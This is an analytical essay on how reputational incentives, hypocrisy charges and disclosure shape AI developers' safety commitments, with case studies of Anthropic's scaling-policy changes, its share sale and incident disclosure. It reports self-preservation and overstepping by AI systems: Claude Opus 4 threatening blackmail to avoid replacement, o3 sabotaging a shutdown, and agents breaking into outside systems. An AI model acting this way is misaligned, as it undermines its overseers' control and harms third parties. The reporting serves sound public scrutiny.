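The American export order adds to this problem. European customers that relied on Fable 5 or on OpenAI's restricted model had to deal with a decision made in Washington, however careful the developer had been. Anthropic's fight with Trump could make it look more independent to Europeans, or less dependable as a supplier. Few polls ask Europeans about individual AI developers, so there is no good evidence for either effect.

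## Whether fear of a hypocrisy charge makes developers drop safety language

The best evidence of strategic silence comes from companies that hid environmental certifications they had earned. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) examined which companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a prominent environmental certification, kept quiet about their membership.

The two researchers write on LSE's business blog that they searched the companies' sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory filings from 1999 to 2014. Most companies advertised their membership, and the share rose from 15% in the index's first year to 78% in 2014. But companies that had recently faced an oil spill, an environmental lawsuit or a similar setback were less likely to mention it. Advanced Micro Devices, a chipmaker, belonged to the index for 14 years in a row and said so in its yearly report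 every year except the two when it faced a lawsuit over plans to build a campus on environmentally sensitive land.

Companies were more likely to stay silent when the bad event directly contradicted what the certificate implied. This tendency was stronger for companies with a good environmental reputation, and where the audience understood and valued the certificate. By analogy, Anthropic should have been the developer most tempted to stop talking about safety after its AI agents broke into outside systems.

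Carlos and Lewis inferred the motive from the pattern of disclosure. A company in a lawsuit may also go quiet because its lawyers worry about how the other side will use its statements, whether or not anyone would call it a hypocrite. A certificate is also a small part of a chipmaker's image, so the company loses little by dropping it. Anthropic would find it much harder to stop mentioning safety, because safety is its stated reason for existing.

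### Telling silence from retreat

A developer practises strategic silence if it continues a safety practice but stops publicizing it to avoid scrutiny. Suppose OpenAI kept testing how its models respond to talk of self-harm but stopped publishing the scores because the Raine family's lawyers had quoted them. Users would still be protected, but outsiders could no longer see the results. If OpenAI instead ended the tests because they cost too much, it would be abandoning a commitment, and users would lose the protection too.

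A developer might also withdraw a promise because it expects to break it soon. Fear of looking hypocritical could be the motive here too, but the claim is about to become false, so this isn't strategic silence either.

Silence is harder to detect in AI than in Carlos and Lewis's study. The sustainability index they studied publishes its list of members, so they could see which companies were keeping quiet about their certification. Most AI safety work isn't certified, so outsiders can't tell a developer that hides it from one that doesn't do it. The changes they can examine are mostly changes to published promises.

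| Change | Earlier position | Later position | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Principles, February 2025 | A list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and some surveillance | No list; a general promise of human oversight and respect for international law | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |
| Anthropic's policy, March 2025 | Would define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it | Reconsiders its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards | The old rule added needless complexity |
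| OpenAI's safety framework, April 2025 | Requirements that did not depend on rivals | May adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Its rules should reflect a changed risk landscape |
| OpenAI's mission in its tax return for 2024 | AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | To ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" | None in the return |
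| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay required only in certain competitive situations | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |

None of these is a clear case of strategic silence. Google and OpenAI weakened their promises, but both published the new text. The closest candidate is OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its tax return, since the company continued to test its models. But Aaronson and Moreno found that OpenAI's website still presented safety as central to its mission in 2025.

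OpenAI may have dropped the rest of its old sentence for legal reasons. It filed the return in November 2025, just after a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares in its business, so the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" was no longer true and could have invited a lawsuit. OpenAI may also have wanted to be consistent with its 2018 charter, which has wording similar to the shorter sentence.

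### Google's list of forbidden uses

Google wrote its list in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a military contract to analyse drone footage. It published the 2025 version two weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and won its Pentagon contract that July. Competition for government work explains the change at least as well as Google's stated reason, and the two overlap.

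Fear of a hypocrisy charge may also have contributed. In 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter arguing that contracts with military organisations went against the company's AI principles. When Google deleted the list, it removed the text its staff were using against it. But it could have answered them by giving up the contracts, so its wish to do the work must have mattered more.

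### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise dates from the policy's first version in 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original commitment that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. GovAI, a research institute, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

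Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one:

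- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and the duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their precautions.

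In a close race with even one careless rival, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence is clear enough, which makes a breach hard to prove. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic 2026, its log of policy changes), but any company has that freedom.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. The company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", since it had hoped laws would bind its rivals to similar rules.

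Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before competition had forced the company to break it. A company would do this if it expected to break the promise and would rather be criticized for changing a policy than for violating one. But it would also do this if it sincerely thought that pausing alone would be harmful.

The promise was also close to restricting what Anthropic could do. Two weeks earlier, the company had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming difficult to be confident of this. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards before proceeding with a model past that threshold.

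The Pentagon's ultimatum is a weaker explanation, although it came on the same day. A 19-page policy takes longer than an afternoon to write, and this one doesn't cover the limits that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift. Legal exposure may have mattered a little more. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has allowed fines for large developers that break their own published frameworks, which makes a strict framework riskier. But Anthropic says it handles its duties under that law in separate documents.

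### Smaller changes and admissions

The March 2025 change was much quieter. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its fourth safety level, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept the promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later pointed out that it had defined which abilities would trigger ASL-4, but Obsolete replied that the promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests.

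Anthropic had disclosed the change in its policy document's changelog, where most people wouldn't look. It explained there that it had decided not to keep the commitment, but the summary on its website mentions only the new rule that replaced it. Anthropic played down the loss of a promise, unlike the companies in Carlos and Lewis's study, which played down an achievement.

In an earlier, contrasting case, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and reported four places where it had fallen short of the letter of its own rules, including one set of tests that finished three days late. It said that all four posed minimal risk, and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. A company that feared a charge of hypocrisy above all else could have kept the lapses to itself. The episode also suggests that detailed promises weaken because precise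 rules are easier to break in trivial ways, and the simplest remedy is to loosen them.

### Reactions to the new policy

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, called the February change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. In her view, the company had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as the use of Claude in fraud. Her complaint is only partly about the broken promise, since she already thought little of it when Anthropic was keeping it.

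People who had valued the promise were more concerned with trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, subtitled "A Matter of Trust," Mowshowitz asks how far the company broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks the old strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

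*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's defense of the rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. This is accurate. A footnote in the previous version said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But the post also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably.

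Readers disagreed about whether that impression was their own mistake. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier essay about such commitments, which said "if needed, we will delay" development until safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd if this had meant "unless others don't" without saying so. In Jordan and Sommers's terms, the complaint is more about a false signal than a broken promise. Anthropic earned admiration for a commitment that was weaker than it sounded, and the exception was in a footnote.

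The criticism seems to have had little commercial effect. Claude's downloads surged only four days later, during the dispute with the Pentagon, and most of the new users probably never heard about the scaling policy.

### The resignation

Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, criticised both companies when he left Anthropic in September (Fortune, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible.

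Readers may disagree about whether this is kinder to Anthropic. It credits the staff with sincerity, but people often judge someone who knowingly takes a risk more harshly than someone who doesn't see it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes, most of which had been aimed at OpenAI. That is some evidence that AI researchers had been more lenient towards Anthropic, though it is also the younger company and had fewer former employees to criticise it.

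Anthropic responded by talking more about safety. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson saying that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace the release of powerful models. Amodei then published his essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and offered to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Strategic silence predicts that Anthropic would talk less about safety, because the hacking incidents and the resignation had contradicted its claims in the area where its reputation was strongest.

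### The statement of November 18

The most direct attack on Anthropic's reputation came the day before its shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published the "MisAnthropic Statement". It ends by declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories' main charge was that Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

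At least 80 prominent people signed at first, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and two Nobel laureates, Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. The total later passed 1,000. The list also includes Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). People who disagree about how fast AI should advance could agree that Anthropic's image was misleading. Some also had other reasons to sign. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI on safety.

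Hendrycks argued that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments. This is an accusation of hypocrisy in the strict sense, and the organisers said Anthropic's image was part of the reason for it. In Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, they wrote that Anthropic had cultivated a responsible image more carefully than any other developer. xAI, which got an F on the Safety Index, faced no comparable statement. But the organisers also believe Anthropic has pushed self-improvement harder than its rivals by concentrating on coding, and a share sale is a natural occasion for a campaign. Either reason could have led them to single out Anthropic regardless of its image. Exame also points out that the letter criticises the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models.

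The evidence for the lobbying charge is mixed. Mint reports that the group accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. In 2024 Anthropic did ask for substantial changes to SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. It then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it later supported SB 53. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, so it was a party to that dispute.

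The same newsletter has some evidence for leniency, arguing that Anthropic enjoys a "halo effect" among AI safety organisations and has received little criticism from them. One explanation it offers is a widespread assumption that Anthropic is the most responsible developer, which would be reputational insurance. It also claims that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety work, so researchers who criticise the company risk their grants and careers. "Only" is an exaggeration, since large foundations have paid for much of this research, but the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the share sale greatly increased the value of that equity. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a safety researcher's mild response comes from goodwill or from financial dependence.

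### The share sale

Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares, the most raised in any initial public offering, at a price that valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, Mint reported. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* gives a market value of $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. That is only about 17% higher, but the share price rose by more than 34%, so the two valuations probably count shares differently.

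The statement may still have had an effect, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without it. Banks normally price new shares below what they expect buyers to pay, and a first-day rise is common. Investors may also have read the main accusation as good news. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and counts this as a competitive advantage. The critics were describing the same thing, and investors seeking a profit have little reason to punish it.

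If the same critics publish something similar now that the shares trade every day, researchers could run an event study, which would be a fairer test.

### From promises to warnings

Anthropic hasn't dropped its safety language in the prospectus, whose 93 pages of risk factors include the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a risk factor warns of a danger without promising to prevent it. Investors can sue over a serious danger that a prospectus leaves out, so a company has a legal incentive to list every danger it can think of. It has no similar incentive to promise to prevent them. Legal exposure can therefore push a company to warn more and promise less, even if nobody accuses it of hypocrisy.

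Plaintiffs can also use developers' warnings against them in court. On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI, and in their complaint they quote leaders of all five companies acknowledging severe threats. If courts accept such statements as evidence of recklessness, developers will have a reason to keep their fears to themselves. Withholding those fears would be closer to strategic silence than any of the changes to frameworks, since the fears are presumably real.

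The prospectus departs most clearly from Anthropic's earlier claims on the subject of speed. Amodei has often said that in the summer of 2022 he held back a powerful chatbot because of its risks, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The prospectus presents fast development as a selling point. METR reported in the autumn that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Amodei says the company is still holding back, and on the day of the sale he told CNBC that it could drive at 200 miles an hour and was choosing 90.

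*Saturday Night Live* had already mocked the contradiction in September, when an actor playing Amodei said of the industry's leaders, "We do not condone what we are doing". Another line from the sketch, "I urge you to urge me to stop", appeared on a protester's sign outside Anthropic's headquarters on the first day of trading.

Amodei's pledge that morning to take as long as necessary over safety had no condition about competitors, although Anthropic had explained in its February policy why it needed one. The February policy might allow Anthropic to release a model before finishing its own checks if a careless rival caught up, but Amodei's pledge would not.

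## What the comparison predicts about developers' incentives

If Anthropic ever breaks the pledge Amodei made on the day of the share sale, the pledge will do the company more harm than silence would have. Until then, it may help the company win customers, staff and officials' trust. A simple formula can show when a developer gains by making such a claim.

### One formula for both effects

Suppose a developer has a probability p of an incident in a given year, and an incident would cost it L if it had never claimed to be careful. Its expected loss is pL. If it does make the claim, its expected loss becomes

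pL(1 − ak + hkm)

Goodwill reduces the loss by ak, and the contradiction increases it by hkm. Goodwill applies to every incident, while the hypocrisy penalty applies only to incidents in the area of the claim. The values in the table are invented, and the last column illustrates each quantity with a case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of an incident in a year | 0.2 | Both OpenAI and Anthropic had several incidents with agents in 2026 |
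| L | Loss from an incident without a safety claim | 100 | Grok's sexualised images drew far more official action than its hateful posts |
| k | Share of the audience that knows the claim | 0.5 | 47% of American voters had heard of Anthropic in March 2026 |
| a | Leniency among people who know the claim | 0.3 | Slightly milder press coverage of Anthropic for about a week |
| h | Hypocrisy penalty among the same people | 0.6 | State lawsuits that quote OpenAI's mission |
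| m | Share of incidents in the claimed area | 0 to 1 | High for escaped agents, low for pirated books |

Without a claim, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The claim raises it to 23 if every incident falls in the claimed area (m = 1) and lowers it to 17 if none does (m = 0). At m = 0.5, the claim does not change the expected loss.

The goodwill and disappointment from a claim always cancel at a/h, whatever the value of k. Wider awareness increases a claim's benefit or harm, but doesn't turn one into the other. This result assumes that the same people feel both the goodwill and the disappointment. In practice, some people learn of a claim only when it fails. If only a quarter of the audience knew the claim beforehand and half knew it afterwards, the effects would cancel at m = 0.25, and a claim would do harm in more cases.

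### Making a claim and keeping it

A safety claim also brings a benefit, g, from recruits, business customers and officials who prefer a careful developer. Withdrawing the claim brings a loss, r. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that m = 1, g = 1 and r = 4. A newcomer expects to lose 23 − 1 = 22 if it makes the claim and 20 if it doesn't, so it makes no claim. A developer that has already made the claim also expects to lose 22 if it keeps it, but 20 + 4 = 24 if it withdraws it, so it keeps it.

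With these numbers, a newcomer would make the claim only if p were below about 7%, while an existing claimant would keep it until p reached 33%. The formula predicts that safety branding will last longest at companies that adopted it when incidents were rare, and that developers founded later will promise less. Anthropic, founded in 2021, talked more about safety after its hacking incidents, while xAI, founded two years later, advertised a chatbot with fewer limits. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and their founders' beliefs explain the difference at least as well.

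Developers should also prefer claims about dangers that seldom cause visible incidents, because this keeps m low. The dangers covered by safety frameworks seldom caused such incidents until 2026, when agents began breaking into outside systems. A developer can also lower m by wording its claims narrowly, but a narrow claim is easier to disprove in court. The lawyers who applied OpenAI's mission to the care of a distressed teenager were in effect trying to raise m.

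The same claim changes how much a developer gains from preventing incidents. A safeguard that halves p from 0.2 to 0.1 would save 10 for a developer with no claim, 11.5 for a claimant whose incidents all fall in the claimed area, and 8.5 for a claimant protected by goodwill, with m = 0. If the safeguard costs 11, only the second developer would buy it. The hypocrisy penalty may therefore discourage companies from making promises while giving those that make them a stronger reason to be careful. Leniency has the opposite effects, just as fire insurance can make an owner less careful about fire.

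When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, r took the form of news reports and lost trust. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026), a Bloomberg story, recalled that the company had "for years billed itself as a safer alternative" and called the change one of the most dramatic policy shifts in the industry. Reports like this also keep the old claim in people's minds. A company may bear r and still face some hypocrisy penalty at its next incident, which gives it another reason to keep a claim it has made.

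Mowshowitz argued that a company suffers for going back on its word even if the promise was a mistake, but he thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the old rule. If others think as he does, developers will do best to withdraw a promise before an incident shows that they have broken it. Withdrawal should also be less damaging when several rivals do it at about the same time, as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did.

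The benefit can also come long before the drawbacks. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic's staff gained social acceptance from people who believed the policy bound the company. A developer could collect that benefit early and withdraw the promise once it became burdensome. If audiences learn to expect this, g will shrink for every developer, including those that mean to keep their word. Mowshowitz already gives new commitments less weight.

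### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p as fixed, although a developer that makes a safety claim may also do more safety work. It assumes a single audience, while developers face parents, officials, investors and customers who have heard different claims and care about different harms. It covers only one year, so it can't show repeated incidents wearing out goodwill. It also leaves out rivals, whose incidents may lead to regulation of the whole industry, and executives who sincerely fear AI and may make a safety claim even when it loses money.

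It also assumes that the developer bears the whole loss. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a game-theoretic study of companies that build products on another company's AI model, instead assumes that accidents hurt the companies selling the products. The model's provider suffers no direct damage to its reputation and has no legal liability. Both can spend on safety, but the provider has less reason to. The assumption about reputation is too strong for the incidents with Anthropic's own agents, because headlines named the company. It may be close to the truth for a chatbot that a bank or shop builds on Claude, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses.

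### When disclosure pays

Suppose a developer finds a problem that nobody else knows about. To use invented figures, it would lose 10 units by publishing the problem and 25 if somebody else exposed it, because people would also resent the concealment. A company that cares only about its losses will publish if the chance of exposure is above 40%. If it has promised to be open, it might lose 40 units from exposure, and it will then publish if the chance is above 25%. A penalty for hypocrisy can therefore make a developer disclose more.

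Publishing safety findings can damage a developer's reputation even when nobody has been hurt. In May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included a detailed assessment of possible misaligned behaviour for the first time. In one test, Anthropic placed Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it emails saying that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had designed the scenario so that its only options were to accept replacement or manipulate someone.

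Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) is typical of the headlines. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) described a social media backlash over another test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for wrongdoing. Some people said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman worried that other companies would see this reaction and disclose less.

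Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had also drawn criticism, for late or missing safety reports, while Anthropic had published a full one at launch. But people who follow AI closely notice a missing report, whereas anybody can understand a headline about blackmail. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, said that only a small minority of people need such information.

As with the escaped agents, the developer that published more may have looked worse than it was. Days after Anthropic's report, the research group Palisade said that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You* quotes David Manheim's analogy of a car company that is the only one to publicly count the people its cars kill. That company would look "monstrously unsafe" but would also have the clearest incentive to lower the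 number.

Larger samples suggest that companies rarely volunteer information after an incident. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of AI failures. The database's editors tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from the companies responsible. Only five were official responses that a company volunteered, and none explained in any detail what the company had learned. The rest were mostly remarks to journalists or reactions from other people.

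Companies' responses seemed to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused users in 2016, but opened a formal investigation within a month when another incident harmed an organisation. When no regulator had power over a harm to users, large companies responded superficially or not at all. Richards and colleagues also found no responses from large developers to incidents where another business had deployed their language model. This supports the assumption that a provider can avoid blame for what its customers build.

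The database reflects what English-language media cover and what a few volunteers submit, so its percentages don't apply to AI incidents in general. It also predates the long reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026. Those reports do fit one of its patterns, in that most victims of the escaped agents were organisations.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk warnings that the companies responsible filed before and after each one. American law requires listed companies to file these warnings. In half the cases (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%).

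| Type of incident | Share whose risk type the company disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 67% |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 2% |
| All 1,901 incidents | 50% |

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose a harm in their filings mainly when somebody can make them pay for it. The share of incidents for which companies failed to disclose the risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but most of the new warnings are general. Companies that had already named the relevant risk usually added nothing about it after the incident.

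Two Claude models did most of the labelling, though a human coder agreed closely with the main one on a sample of 100 incidents. The matching is loose, since any warning about the same type of risk counts. The analysis also leaves out private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

A study by Jiang and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Companies that disclose more may differ in other ways, but the finding resembles the results of the experiments on honest hypocrites. A developer that wants to limit its losses therefore has an incentive to warn investors about broad types of danger and say little about particular failures. Anthropic's prospectus did give broad warnings, but its reports on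 its agents also described particular failures.

### The press as an informal regulator

Without strong laws, a developer's losses depend largely on whether users learn what it does. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues model this in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, where developers choose between safe and unsafe products. Safe products cost an extra c to make, but a developer earns b whenever a user adopts its product, safe or not. Users gain from safe products and lose from unsafe ones, and in the main simulations the loss is twice the gain.

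Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow a news outlet. A careful outlet charges a fee and judges developers correctly with probability q. A careless one is free and no better than a coin toss. If every user followed the careful outlet, a safe developer would earn qb − c and an unsafe one (1 − q)b, so safety would pay when

(2q − 1)b > c

With the researchers' values of q = 0.9, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, the left side is 0.32 and developers are clearly better off developing safely. If q fell to 0.6, the left side would be 0.08 and they would no longer be better off doing so. In the simulations, which also include users who ignore the careful outlet, safe development broke down once c passed about 0.25.

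Developers' good behaviour doesn't last in the model. Once most products are safe, users stop paying for information and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then exploit these users until careful news becomes worth paying for again. By analogy, a developer with a strong safety reputation may face less checking and so have more room to cut corners. In the model, 38.6% of the starting mixtures the researchers tried led to a population with only unsafe products and no users, although the population could escape that state in simulations with random changes of strategy.

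Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model leaves out governments, biased media outlets and harm to people who don't use the product. It also has no penalty for hypocrisy, because its outlets judge developers by what they do and never compare that with what they claim. The model's outlets are equally likely to misjudge safe and unsafe developers, but the blackmail headlines suggest that real outlets may more often misjudge developers that publish their test results. If so, more press attention could discourage openness.

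### Whether visible standards pull rivals upward

Anthropic argues that a careful developer leads its rivals to be more careful too, which it calls a "race to the top". It expects that if customers, recruits and officials see one company meet a high standard and still compete, they will demand the same of the others. In the formula, one developer's claim raises what its rivals gain by making the same claim. Anthropic says this partly worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own in September 2023, and California, New York and the European Union later began to expect or require such documents.

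The order of events supports Anthropic's account, but governments were also pressing developers in the same direction, through the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Seoul summit of 2024. A rival can also influence a developer, as when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own test records.

Critics reply that competition doesn't reach every developer. Meta published its safety framework about 17 months after Anthropic's, and improving some developers' practices doesn't stop the least careful one from causing a disaster. These critics want laws that set a minimum standard for everyone. Anthropic supports some such laws, so the disagreement is mostly about how much voluntary standards can do before they pass.

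A leader that lowers its standard may also lead its rivals to lower theirs. Mowshowitz thinks that by dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic made other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety and encouraged those who wanted to press ahead anyway. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), published a week after the change, described it as part of a wider loosening and cited Hassabis's warning that pressure to outpace rivals can lead to reckless decisions. Anthropic itself had blamed competition for the change. If Mowshowitz and Anthropic are both right, each developer that lowers its standard gives the others a reason to do the same, and r falls for all of them.
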